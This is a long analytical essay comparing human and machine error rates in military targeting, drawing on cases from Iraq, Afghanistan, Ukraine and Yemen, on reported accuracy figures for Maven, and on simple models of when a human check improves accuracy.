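A machine would still need a rule for what to do with an unidentified aircraft that is approaching from a military airfield and not answering. If the Navy had programmed Crowe's reasoning into the ship, software could have read the altitude correctly and fired anyway. The time limit would also remain, because it depended on how far away an Iranian fighter could launch a missile.

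Expecting an enemy is harder to classify. Software isn't motivated by revenge or a sense that an attack is due, but its training data and threshold can also bias it toward finding an enemy. After the airport bombing, a commander who feared a second attack might have set the threshold low enough to flag the white Toyota. But the software might at least have applied the same standard in the eighth hour as in the first, whereas people who watch a suspect for that long tend to look for confirmation.

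Machines would make almost all the same errors when the intelligence is bad. The bomb that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 went to the coordinates it was given. If an old database lists a school as a barracks, as may have happened at Minab in 2026, a program that relies on the database will treat the school as a barracks. Decision-support software, as distinct from an autonomous weapon, could help by detecting conflicts between records the military already holds. A simple automatic comparison of the gunship's coordinates with the no-strike list might have saved the hospital in Kunduz. Lewis and Ilachinski propose tools of this kind, including one that warns operators when the vehicle they are tracking is no longer the one they started with.

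Automation would change communication failures more than it would eliminate them. A shared computer record could have shown both controllers on the radar plane that the Black Hawks had permission to be there. But programs can also lose track of which object a message refers to, as the tracking-number account of the Vincennes illustrates. A crew that loses its data link can still ask someone by radio, while an autonomous weapon that loses its link has only what it carried at launch.

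Some troops also harm civilians out of revenge or disregard for their lives. In 2012 Staff Sergeant Robert Bales murdered Afghan villagers, including children. War on the Rocks distinguishes his case from the thousands of American investigations into civilian casualties where troops may have broken no law. Milder hostility is more common. In a US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and Marines reported hitting a non-combatant or damaging property when there was no need. Troops who feel hostile toward civilians may also be quicker to mistake them for threats, although nobody has measured how many misidentifications happen this way.

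A machine wouldn't act out of hatred, but it would carry out the orders of a commander who did, and it would not report him. An army that doesn't much care about civilians could set a low threshold for striking.

### Can anyone state a human error rate?

Khan and Gopal's survey implies that about 10% of coalition strikes in their sample were wrongful. The coalition's own figures for the same air campaign imply about 0.3%, assuming that half of the deadly strikes it admitted were misidentifications, the share Lewis found in Afghanistan. Both figures are shares of strikes, so neither is a false-positive or false-negative rate.

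Even perfect records wouldn't give a single error rate for all soldiers. Common Dreams (2013) reported that Lewis, using military data from Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011, found drone strikes "an order of magnitude" more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft, although people approved both kinds. The drones may have had harder targets, or their crews may have had less training in avoiding harm, but either way a single average would hide the difference. Lewis and Ilachinski warn that a higher rate in one operation doesn't necessarily mean the force performed badly, because the terrain, the type of operation and the enemy's use of civilians as cover all affect the rate. Rates also change as forces revise their procedures.

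A researcher could probably build a usable estimate of the error rate for a checkpoint or an air-defence crew from exercises and good records, but any figure for humans in general depends mostly on who counted and where. For example, a weapon that struck the wrong people 2% of the time would have a fifth of the error rate that Khan and Gopal's survey found for coalition aircrews, but about six times the rate the coalition itself reported.

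## How accurate are machines at identifying targets?

Machines are better than people at stopping a missile that is seconds away from a ship. In the best-known comparison, from 2024, software did clearly worse than trained analysts at identifying vehicles and other objects in military imagery. No army appears to have published an error rate for software on the hardest task, telling a fighter from a civilian.

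Most published figures measure how often a weapon hit something. A drone can hit the target its software selected even when the software selected the wrong one.

### Missiles and aircraft in open sky

Machines identify a target most easily when little else resembles it. The radar on a warship's Phalanx gun measures the distance, speed and direction of approaching objects. Hardly anything except a missile flies low, fast and straight at a warship, so a simple rule about speed and heading can pick out most real threats. If a sailor had to approve each burst, the approval would often come too late.

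Ukraine also uses a network of microphones called Zvook to detect aerial threats, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report for which the Washington think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Zvook's software separates aerial threats from the sounds of cars, birds and people, then sorts the threats by type, such as helicopters, cruise missiles or drones with petrol engines. The system can detect a drone up to 4.8 km away and usually reports it within 12 seconds. CSIS gives Zvook's false-positive rate as 1.6%.

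CSIS doesn't say what that 1.6% is a share of. If 1.6% of the alarms are false, the network is very good. If the software mistakes 1.6% of harmless sounds for threats, a microphone that picks up 1,000 passing cars in a night would raise about 16 false alarms. Either way, a false alarm does little harm, because Ukrainian crews use the alerts to decide when to switch on their radars. There is no published test of human listeners on the same sounds, but people could hardly listen to every microphone across 20,000 square kilometres all night.

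Interception rates are a poor guide to how accurately machines identify targets. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine's kill rate against Russian jet-powered drones reached 55% in September 2026. Some of the other 45% may have outrun the interceptors even if the defenders identified them all correctly.

Identifying targets in open sky also becomes much harder when airliners and friendly jets are present, as in the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns. Speed and heading alone can't reliably distinguish those aircraft from threats.

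### Vehicles in images

Software that looks for vehicles in camera footage scans the picture for objects of interest, assigns each one to the most likely category, and then tracks it from frame to frame. Engineers call this automatic target recognition. A neural network, a program that engineers train on many labelled pictures until it can label new ones, usually assigns the category. It returns the category that best fits its training examples, along with a score.

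ZIR is a Ukrainian kit that can be fitted to almost any strike drone. According to CSIS, it can lock on to a target from 1 km away, and its categories include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. CSIS puts its "precision" at roughly 90 centimetres, which describes how close the drone gets to its aim point. A drone could meet that figure and still hit a farmer's van that it had misidentified. CSIS gives no figure for precision in the statistical sense, which is the share of the kit's identifications that are correct.

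The best-documented system is Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to help analysts deal with more drone video than they could watch. Its first field trial, later that year, used video from a small surveillance drone in the Middle East. The original report of that trial, Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), put Maven's accuracy at identifying people, cars and types of building at about 60% in the first few days and about 80% after just over a week and several software updates.

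The later figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. Maven's error rate was therefore about two and a half times the analysts'. Military Times, which also cites Bloomberg, adds that Maven's accuracy dropped below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

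The fall in Maven's reported accuracy, from 80% in 2017 to 60% in 2024, probably doesn't mean the software got worse, because the two reports describe different tasks. In 2017 it was labelling objects in one type of drone's video over one area, and engineers had spent a week adjusting it to that area. By 2024 it was combining satellite pictures, radar and infrared to look for military equipment in several countries. Nobody has published a test of both versions on the same pictures.

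Neither summary of the 2024 comparison separates missed targets from civilian objects that Maven labelled as military, although only the second kind of error leads to a wrongful strike. Neither gives the analysts' accuracy in bad weather either. People also see poorly through snow and fog, so comparing Maven's 30% in those conditions with the analysts' overall 84% would be unfair. The analysts' overall lead of 24 points is harder to discount.

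These figures are from before the Pentagon added large language models to Maven, though Military Times quoted them in the present tense in 2026. The newer public figures are about speed. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before that change and 5,000 after it. Maven may well identify objects more accurately now, but the Pentagon has not published a figure that would show whether it does. If its accuracy has stayed the same, five times as many targets would mean five times as many mistakes a day.

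In 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. Matviyuk sells drones and supports giving them more autonomy, so he had little reason to understate what they can do, but his figure is an estimate with no test data behind it. It also covers only missed targets, not how often the software would mistake a tractor for a tank. Military Times presents the Maven figures as confirmation, but they measured something else.

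CSIS is more optimistic and claims that AI can pick out decoys and camouflaged vehicles that fool the human eye. But its report also lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. The report relies on interviews, many of them with companies that make these systems, and gives no test results to support the claim. Matviyuk's account seems more reliable about the front line in 2026, though he didn't say how many camouflaged vehicles a human pilot would find.

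### Hitting what a person has chosen

Ukraine's most impressive figures are for steering drones. Many of its drones are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies using live video from a nose camera. According to CSIS, adding automatic guidance for the final approach raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still cited those figures in 2026.

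In these systems, the pilot finds the target, confirms it and locks the software onto it. The software then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. This helps because Russian jammers often cover the 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so a pilot steering manually loses control just before impact. The video can also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit.

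How much the software improves on a pilot depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. The software is perhaps twice as good as the best pilots. These figures are estimates from interviews, and nobody ran a controlled trial in which pilots and software attacked the same targets. "Success" means hitting within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may be any part of a tank or trench.

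In September 2026 Ukraine published the results of a drone test. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The target was a lightly armoured vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven companies passed.

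The test included too few attempts to show much about reliability. A drone that hit half the time would have an even chance of passing. The published rules also didn't require the drones to ignore a civilian car, so a pass is evidence only of good steering. The organisers said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but that figure measures how widely troops use the guidance, not how accurate it is.

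Steering is still the clearest example of software outperforming people in this war. It probably also prevents some harm to bystanders, because units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and fewer miss. But after the widely used VGI-9 system locks on to a target, the pilot can make small corrections only until the radio link fails. After that, he can't stop the drone, even if a child walks up to the target in the last few seconds.

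### Telling who may be attacked

Recognising a person in a picture is now a fairly ordinary task for software. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that developers train self-targeting drones on thousands of images to recognise broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". A category like ZIR's "infantry" presumably depends on visible features such as uniforms, helmets and rifles. Those features may be enough to identify targets in a trench where everyone is a soldier.

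Under the law of war, whether a person may be attacked depends on conduct as well as appearance, and this is true of soldiers, not only of civilians who join the fighting. A soldier gains protection when he surrenders, or when he is too badly wounded to fight and isn't resisting, even though he is wearing the same uniform and may still have a rifle beside him.

A soldier lying face down in a ditch could be hiding, wounded, dead or trying to surrender, and a single video frame may look the same in all four cases. A pilot can watch him for a minute, fly closer and see whether he pushes his rifle away. Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, but they would have few real examples. People also surrender in improvised ways, and some fighters might copy a recognised gesture to escape attack. The categories that CSIS lists for ZIR include none for surrendering or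 injured soldiers.

The Decoder reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's claim that Russian troops surrendered in 2026 when Ukraine took a position using only drones and ground robots. People remotely controlled the robots in a similar attack in 2024. If they also did so in 2026, someone was watching who could recognise the surrender and stop firing.

Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand a situation the way an operator does. Specialists cited in Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* say that autonomous systems can't fully distinguish soldiers from civilians. These are expert opinions, and neither article gives an error rate.

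Some developers argue that self-targeting drones can identify objects more precisely than a remote pilot can under battlefield conditions, according to International Business Times. This is plausible for some objects, because the software on the drone works from the original camera image, while the pilot may see a delayed, broken-up copy. To support the claim for people, though, developers would have to test software and pilots on the same scenes, including some with surrendering soldiers. Neither they nor those who claim the opposite have published such a test, so nobody can yet say which is better.

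### Two strikes in which software chose

The war in Ukraine has produced two well-publicised cases of drones that reportedly chose their own targets. The first happened near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown to the front with no radio link or video and attacked whatever they found. The Tom's Hardware article *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him: "Everything it sees will be killed." Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

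If each drone attacked separately, those results account for three of the ten. The others may have struck the same targets, missed or found nothing, but there is no public account of which happened. The drones seem to have made no mistakes about who was a combatant, but almost everyone at a heavily contested part of the front would have been one, so the test gives little idea of how well they would distinguish combatants from civilians in an inhabited town. By Kokhanovskyy's description, they would also have killed a surrendering soldier.

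Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the test, and he works in the industry that makes these drones. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and officially Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The article adds that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes such an attack very hard to check.

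More evidence survives from the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike of July 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, Ukrainian investigators found drones with cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The summary also says that the drone that killed three people was flying in a group of about six that gave off no radio signals. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so experts could read its terrain images and see which types of object the engineers had trained it to attack.

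The drone apparently never reached its target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded. Glavcom reports that it clipped a wall. If so, the software may have identified the tanks correctly. The operators had chosen a petrol station as the target, and the crash killed three people nearby. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The strike is therefore poor evidence of how often software misidentifies targets, but good evidence that an autonomous drone can kill civilians without misidentifying anything.

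There is strong but circumstantial evidence that the drone that killed the three civilians was fully autonomous. The New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article doesn't show that drone's wreckage. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, but nobody has published how many it launched or what they hit, so their error rate can't be calculated.

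According to Meduza, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. By late August 2026, no deaths had been reported from attacks in these trials. The results would be valuable, but armies have good military reasons to keep them secret. CSIS notes that Ukrainian companies encrypt their drone software so that Russia can't copy it. Encryption would also keep out investigators trying to learn why a drone had struck a civilian.

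### Why a good test score may not hold

Software usually performs worse when conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Maven's developers trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, and its first trial was in the same region. Even so, the team updated the software six times in about eight days to adjust it to the new location. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, told Government Executive that the location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals absent from some of the earlier videos. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, Maven's training data in 2024 still leaned towards deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments.

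Frequent updates help keep the software from falling behind, but they also make earlier tests less useful. When engineers change the software six times in eight days, the results for the first version may not apply to the seventh. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* makes a similar point about weapons that would keep learning after deployment, since a certificate covers how the weapon behaved when it was tested.

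In war, an opponent also changes conditions on purpose. Both sides in Ukraine use camouflage, inflatable tanks and fake artillery. A decoy that fools the software produces a false positive, which mostly wastes a weapon. Camouflage produces false negatives, which can endanger civilians indirectly. If the software keeps missing hidden vehicles, a commander may lower the decision threshold, which causes more false positives. An army might also hide launchers in ordinary vans. Training the software to find those vans would then make it more likely to flag civilian vans.

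Targeting software can also mislead analysts by reporting high confidence in wrong identifications. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90%, according to an account by General Daniel Simpson that Military Times repeats. Simpson said the Air Force had given the program the wrong training data.

A confidence score like this is trustworthy only if someone has checked it under similar conditions. Letting the weapon fire only above, say, 80% confidence would have stopped few of that program's mistakes. A soldier who can't make out a shape through fog often knows that he can't, and may wait or ask someone else. Engineers can build software that makes no decision when an image looks unlike its training data, but they have to test that ability too. Neither the Maven reports nor the Ukrainian trial results include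 such a test.

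## Is human error fixed while machine error keeps falling?

No reliable error rate exists for people or machines, so some defenders of autonomous weapons argue from the trend. Quillette's 2018 essay *In Defence of Combat Robots* claims that human weaknesses in combat are "well-documented and largely consistent", while technology "improves with every passing week". Its author appears to be Sean Welsh, a philosopher and computer programmer who has written about AI for the magazine, according to Quillette's *Robot Ethics and Colonial Legacies with Sean Welsh* (2025). The essay admits that a machine might misclassify a target or miss a morally important detail. But soldiers panic, rush and lose their tempers, and always have. If they keep making mistakes at the same rate while software improves, the software should eventually make fewer.

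Other writers have made parts of the same argument. The Washington Post's *Robots could eventually replace soldiers in warfare. Is that a good thing?* (2016) described the technology as imperfect but improving. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) observed that opponents of a ban can cite technical progress to argue that machines may someday outperform people. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Bo, another legal scholar, replied by disputing the "Humans vs. AWS" comparison itself and the prediction that autonomous weapons will reach unprecedented accuracy.

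The philosophers Umbrello and De Bellis contrast the psychological volatility of people with the consistency of machines. Human error can still be "largely consistent" overall, because a soldier may be unpredictable from one day to the next while the average across an army hardly changes. The argument depends only on that average staying the same.

### The argument as a model

Let h be the human error rate, here the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, and suppose it never changes. The machine starts with an error rate of m₀, which falls towards a floor, f, that no further improvement can get below. After t years the machine's error rate is:

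m(t) = f + (m₀ − f) × e^(−kt)

The number k sets how fast the error falls. As long as the floor is below the human error rate, the machine overtakes the humans after:

t = (1/k) × ln[(m₀ − f) ÷ (h − f)]

Suppose people err 10% of the time, and the machine starts at a 40% error rate with a floor of 5%. If k is 0.5 a year, the gap between the machine's error rate and its floor shrinks by about 39% each year, and the machine matches the human rate after 2 × ln 7, or about 3.9 years. If the floor is 12%, the machine's error rate never gets as low as the human rate.

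| Years from the start | People | Machine with a 5% floor | Machine with a 12% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 17.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 9.7% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 10% | 5.6% | 12.5% |

Both machines improve quickly in the first two years, and an observer would have trouble telling which one will end up better than people. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of where a machine's error rate will level off. Doubling k would halve the time the first machine takes to outperform people, but no value of k would let the second outperform them.

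The result also depends heavily on the human error rate. If better training cut it from 10% to 6%, the machine with the 5% floor would take 7.1 years to catch up instead of 3.9. If human error fell to 5%, the machine would never catch up.

These numbers are invented, although the 40% happens to match the error rate that Bloomberg reported for Maven in 2024. Estimating k and f for a real system would require testing successive versions on the same task, and no army has published results from such tests.

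### Human error moves

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes and artillery fire on homes. The United Nations mission in the country attributed 828 civilian deaths to the Afghan government and its foreign allies in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. These deaths fell by 47% in two years, while the United States sent tens of thousands more troops.

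The UN figures include people who died near a real target, so they don't measure misidentification alone. Earlier directives and other changes may also explain part of the fall. Still, the soldiers of 2010 were presumably as frightened and tired as those of 2008. Their mistakes could become less deadly even if their weaknesses stayed the same, because the rules kept them from bombing a house just because someone inside might be shooting at them.

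A stricter rule usually works like a higher decision threshold, and an army can raise a machine's threshold too. If the human record improved only because people held fire more often, a fair comparison would set the machine to hold fire more often as well.

Better tools have also changed the record of human error. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, told Jordan Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that today's guided weapons are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War and generally make civilian casualties less likely. Most of that gain is in hitting the target someone has chosen, rather than in choosing it. Horowitz gives the example of a missile that homes in on a radar after launch and would do so even if the radar were on the roof of a school.

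Human error can also get worse, which helps the case for machines. According to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, there are more targets in Ukraine than any operator can review, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Their replacements had probably had less practice, and they had to work at the same speed.

### Two campaigns in Yemen

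The United States has recently fought two air campaigns against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. From January 2024 to January 2025, American and British aircraft struck the Houthis to stop their attacks on ships. From 15 March to 6 May 2025, under a new president, the United States bombed them again in Operation Rough Rider.

Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents during the spring campaign, according to its report *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Middle East Eye reports that Airwars had counted at least 258 civilian deaths from American action in Yemen over the previous 23 years, a period that includes the earlier campaign. Two other groups, Yemen Data Project and the Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights, have counted both campaigns separately. Mwatana visited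 strike sites and interviewed survivors for Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026).

| Civilians killed | 2024–25 campaign | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mwatana, for Costs of War | 5 | 208 |
| Yemen Data Project | 21 | 238 |
| Pentagon | none acknowledged | 153 |

Mwatana's first period begins a few weeks earlier, in December 2023. The groups' counts for the first campaign differ by a factor of four, but by either count the deadlier campaign lasted less than eight weeks.

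A larger number of strikes can't explain much of the difference. An Associated Press report in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives 930 strikes for the first campaign, and Airwars cites more than 1,000 for the second. Using Mwatana's death counts, that is about one civilian killed for every 190 strikes in the first campaign and one for every five in the second. These rates are rough because monitors don't agree on what a strike is. Yemen Data Project counts only 339 for the whole spring campaign.

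But the two campaigns had different targets. The 2024 strikes concentrated on drones and missiles around the coastal province of Hudaydah, whereas the 2025 campaign aimed to eliminate the Houthi leadership and organisation, according to *United Kingdom, United States of America*, an entry in Uppsala University's conflict database (UCDP). Yemen Monitor, citing Airwars, reports that the harm in 2025 fell on dense cities, while the earlier campaign mostly affected less populated areas in the west. Fewer civilians are near a missile launcher on the coast than near an official at home in Sanaa. An autonomous weapon with the same orders would also have had more civilians around its targets in 2025.

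Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who once directed air strikes, told The Intercept (2025) that so many strikes in so short a time stretched the military's capacity to vet targets and estimate civilian harm. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reported that the administration also cut back offices that work to reduce civilian casualties. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a wider review of 884 air operations since 2007, in which Arab investigative journalists linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm a commander may accept. None of these sources separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the targets.

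It is also unclear how many of the deaths came from mistaken identity. Two strikes account for 148 of the 153 deaths that the Pentagon accepts. One hit Ras Isa port and killed 80 people, most of them port staff. The Americans apparently meant to hit the port, so better recognition software would probably not have saved the workers. The other killed 68 people at a detention centre, which the Americans may have misidentified.

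The campaigns in Afghanistan and Yemen are good evidence that strikes approved by people can become many times deadlier for civilians within a few months, but much weaker evidence that Americans became worse at recognising targets. Even so, the argument from falling machine error assumes that the human record is stable, and in both campaigns that record changed when the orders did.

### Machine error falls, and rises again

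In Maven's first trial in 2017, engineers halved the error rate in little more than a week, which fits the claim that machine error keeps falling. But moving the system to a new area would probably have undone some of that progress.

The model can include such setbacks. Suppose that every two years a move to a new country, or a new enemy trick, raises the machine's error rate back to 40%. With k at 0.5, the rate would never fall below about 18%, even with engineers improving the machine the whole time. If they could retrain it as fast as they retrained Maven, it would spend most of those two years near its floor. The error rate therefore depends on how quickly engineers adapt the machine compared with how quickly conditions change.

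An enemy can speed up those changes on purpose. Tumours don't change shape to evade a program that reads X-rays, but in Ukraine each side has good reason to find out what the other's drones recognise and to paint, cover or imitate it. Camouflage fools people too, and a unit new to a country has to relearn what is normal there, so human error would also rise. But soldiers can warn one another about a trick by radio the same afternoon, while identical drones keep making the same mistake until somebody updates them.

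Bad intelligence, such as a database that lists a school as a barracks, is a different kind of limit because it can mislead both a pilot and a drone. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points of human error come from records that would mislead a machine just as badly. Software that recognized every object correctly would still get 4% of strikes wrong, so it could prevent at most 60% of the mistakes. Machines could still overtake people, because the same 4 points count against both. Only mistakes that people would have avoided could keep machines behind. For example, a pilot who sees children in the yard of the supposed barracks may call off the attack, but a weapon that looks only for the building's outline would go ahead.

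The 2018 essay imagined military software that could look north and report a particular model of tank and 27 soldiers wearing the insignia of a named Russian division. It claimed that nobody technical seriously doubted that something with similar abilities could recognise tanks and riflemen. Software can do that, but in 2025 the Ukrainian kit ZIR still sorted targets into categories as broad as "infantry" and "trucks", and a 2026 estimate by the drone maker Ihor Matviyuk suggests that camouflage still hid many targets from such software. Cheap drones don't carry the best software that armies have, so this doesn't refute the essay's optimism. But it suggests that an apparently easy problem can remain unsolved at the front after eight years of weekly improvements.

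AI has improved very quickly since 2024, particularly at mathematics and programming, and many confident claims about what it could never do have proved wrong. It would be rash to assume that targeting is an exception. The newest general models were trained on a very wide range of ordinary pictures and text, so they may need less retraining in a new country than Maven did in 2017.

Still, this progress might not carry over to targeting. A computer can test machine-written code within seconds, and engineers can use millions of such results to improve the program that wrote it. After a strike, it may take months to learn who died, if anyone ever does. The largest models also run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach when its radio link is jammed, so it must rely on the small computer it carries. Improvement is therefore more likely in headquarters, where software can compare records and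 flag contradictions, than in a weapon that must select targets on its own.

There is little evidence from actual campaigns. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed American strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017 and found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. Information on which strikes it assisted is still classified, so the analysis can't establish what would have happened without it. It does show that better performance in tests need not mean fewer civilian deaths.

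### Would more data supply judgment?

Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos (2026) tells this story in *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, as part of a case against letting machines make such decisions.

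He accepts that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He objects to using them in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window might be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers have to infer what people intend from context and social cues, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he thinks more data and computing power won't change this.

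Heller's complaint about idealised soldiers doesn't apply to Ramos, whose main example is his own mistake. But the example makes his conclusion harder to defend, because he was an experienced officer with good troops and several sources of information, and he used his judgment and still got it wrong.

The best reply to Ramos is that civilians need the decision to be right, whether or not the soldier or software making it understands what a child is. Software can record posture, place, time of day and what a person did a minute ago, and compare them with far more cases than one soldier will ever see. If human judgment leads to fewer mistakes, soldiers should make fewer than software when both watch the same street scenes. If they don't, human judgment may still matter for moral reasons, but Ramos couldn't claim that it makes the killing more accurate.

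There is also less reason for a robot to shoot early. The troops who fired too early at Iraqi checkpoints probably did so because waiting could get them killed. A commander can order a machine to let a suspicious car come closer, since the worst outcome is a destroyed machine. This would reduce mistakes even if the machine were no better than a soldier at reading intent. Waiting is only an option where no friendly troops are close enough to be hurt, and in Ramos's fight the Rangers were all over the ridge.

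Ramos's argument about data is stronger. To learn from the crouching child, software needs a record of what the child was doing. Soldiers who held fire and moved on often never found out, and if they fired, the report may contain only what they believed at the time. Training on more such reports would also teach the software the soldiers' mistakes. Armies could stage scenes with actors, but actors are unlikely to reproduce everything frightened civilians do. These are limits of the data armies have, not the permanent limit on computers that Ramos claims, but they are enough to explain why progress in other fields may not help on the street he describes for some time.

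The Quillette essay doesn't take this difficulty seriously enough. It treats much of proportionality as a problem a look-up table could solve, by matching a tank to an anti-tank missile and a soldier to a bullet, and remarks that harder cases, such as a tank beside a kindergarten, don't seem impossible. But in close combat, somebody first has to decide whether the person in the window is a soldier at all, which is harder than choosing the right missile for a tank.

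### The version that survives

People's errors rise and fall with their orders, training and workload, and software that improves on one battlefield can get worse on the next. The general argument that human error is fixed while machine error keeps falling therefore fails, and nobody can use the progress of AI in general to predict when machines will make fewer errors than people.

A narrower version of the claim holds up well. Machine error can fall below that of the people who now do a task if the task stays much the same from day to day and engineers can check the results and correct the software faster than an enemy can change the conditions. Stopping missiles aimed at a ship already fits that description. Recognising tanks in open country may fit it soon. Picking out fighters in a town probably won't for some time, mainly because of the missing records.

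One advantage of machines is that a tested program stays as accurate as it was if conditions don't change, while an army can lose its good habits in a few months when experienced people leave or new leaders change its priorities. Those leaders could still lower the program's threshold for identifying targets, though.

People can use the same software. If its warnings let them avoid half their mistakes, their error rate in the model would fall from 10% to 5%, and a machine whose error rate can't go below 5% would never do better than them on its own. This assumes people can tell which warnings are right and heed only those.

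## Does a human check make a machine's targeting decision more accurate?

A human check can prevent nearly all of a machine's wrongful strikes or hardly any, depending on how the person does the checking. In the invented town of 10,000 people, the machine flags 194 of the 200 combatants and 294 civilians, so the number of civilians wrongly struck could range from near zero to nearly 294.

Suppose the army requires a person to approve each strike, and gives the job to the human reviewer from the same example, who recognises 80% of combatants and mistakes 1% of civilians for combatants. If this reviewer judges every flagged person independently of the machine, only about 3 of the 294 civilians stay on the list, but the reviewer also rejects 39 of the 194 combatants. A reviewer who is rushed, or who trusts the machine, might instead approve 96% of the people it flags, which would leave 282 civilians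 on the list.

| Who decides | Combatants struck | Civilians struck | Civilians as a share of those struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 160 | 98 | 38% |
| Machine alone | 194 | 294 | 60% |
| Machine, then an independent reviewer | 155 | 3 | 2% |
| Machine, then a reviewer who approves 96% | 186 | 282 | 60% |
| Machine with a stricter threshold, no reviewer | 155 | 13 | 8% |

The last row uses the earlier assumption that the machine's scores form two bell curves. This row matters because raising the threshold takes little time, so a human check is worth the extra time only if it does better than a higher threshold.

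In the town, the independent reviewer spares seven or eight civilians for each combatant who escapes as a result. Over the trench system with 8,000 soldiers and 2,000 civilians, the same reviewer would spare about 59 civilians and let 1,552 soldiers escape. An army might reasonably want the check in the town but not over the trenches.

### What the sums assume

The figure of 3 civilians comes from applying the machine's 3% error rate to 9,800 civilians, then the reviewer's 1% error rate to the 294 the machine flags. This is valid only if civilians who fool the machine are no more likely than others to fool the reviewer. But a man carrying a length of pipe may look like a rifleman to both. In the worst case, all 98 civilians whom the reviewer would have flagged unaided are among the machine's 294. The check would then leave 98 civilians on the list, even though the machine's output has not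 influenced the reviewer. The machine could have done better by itself with a stricter threshold.

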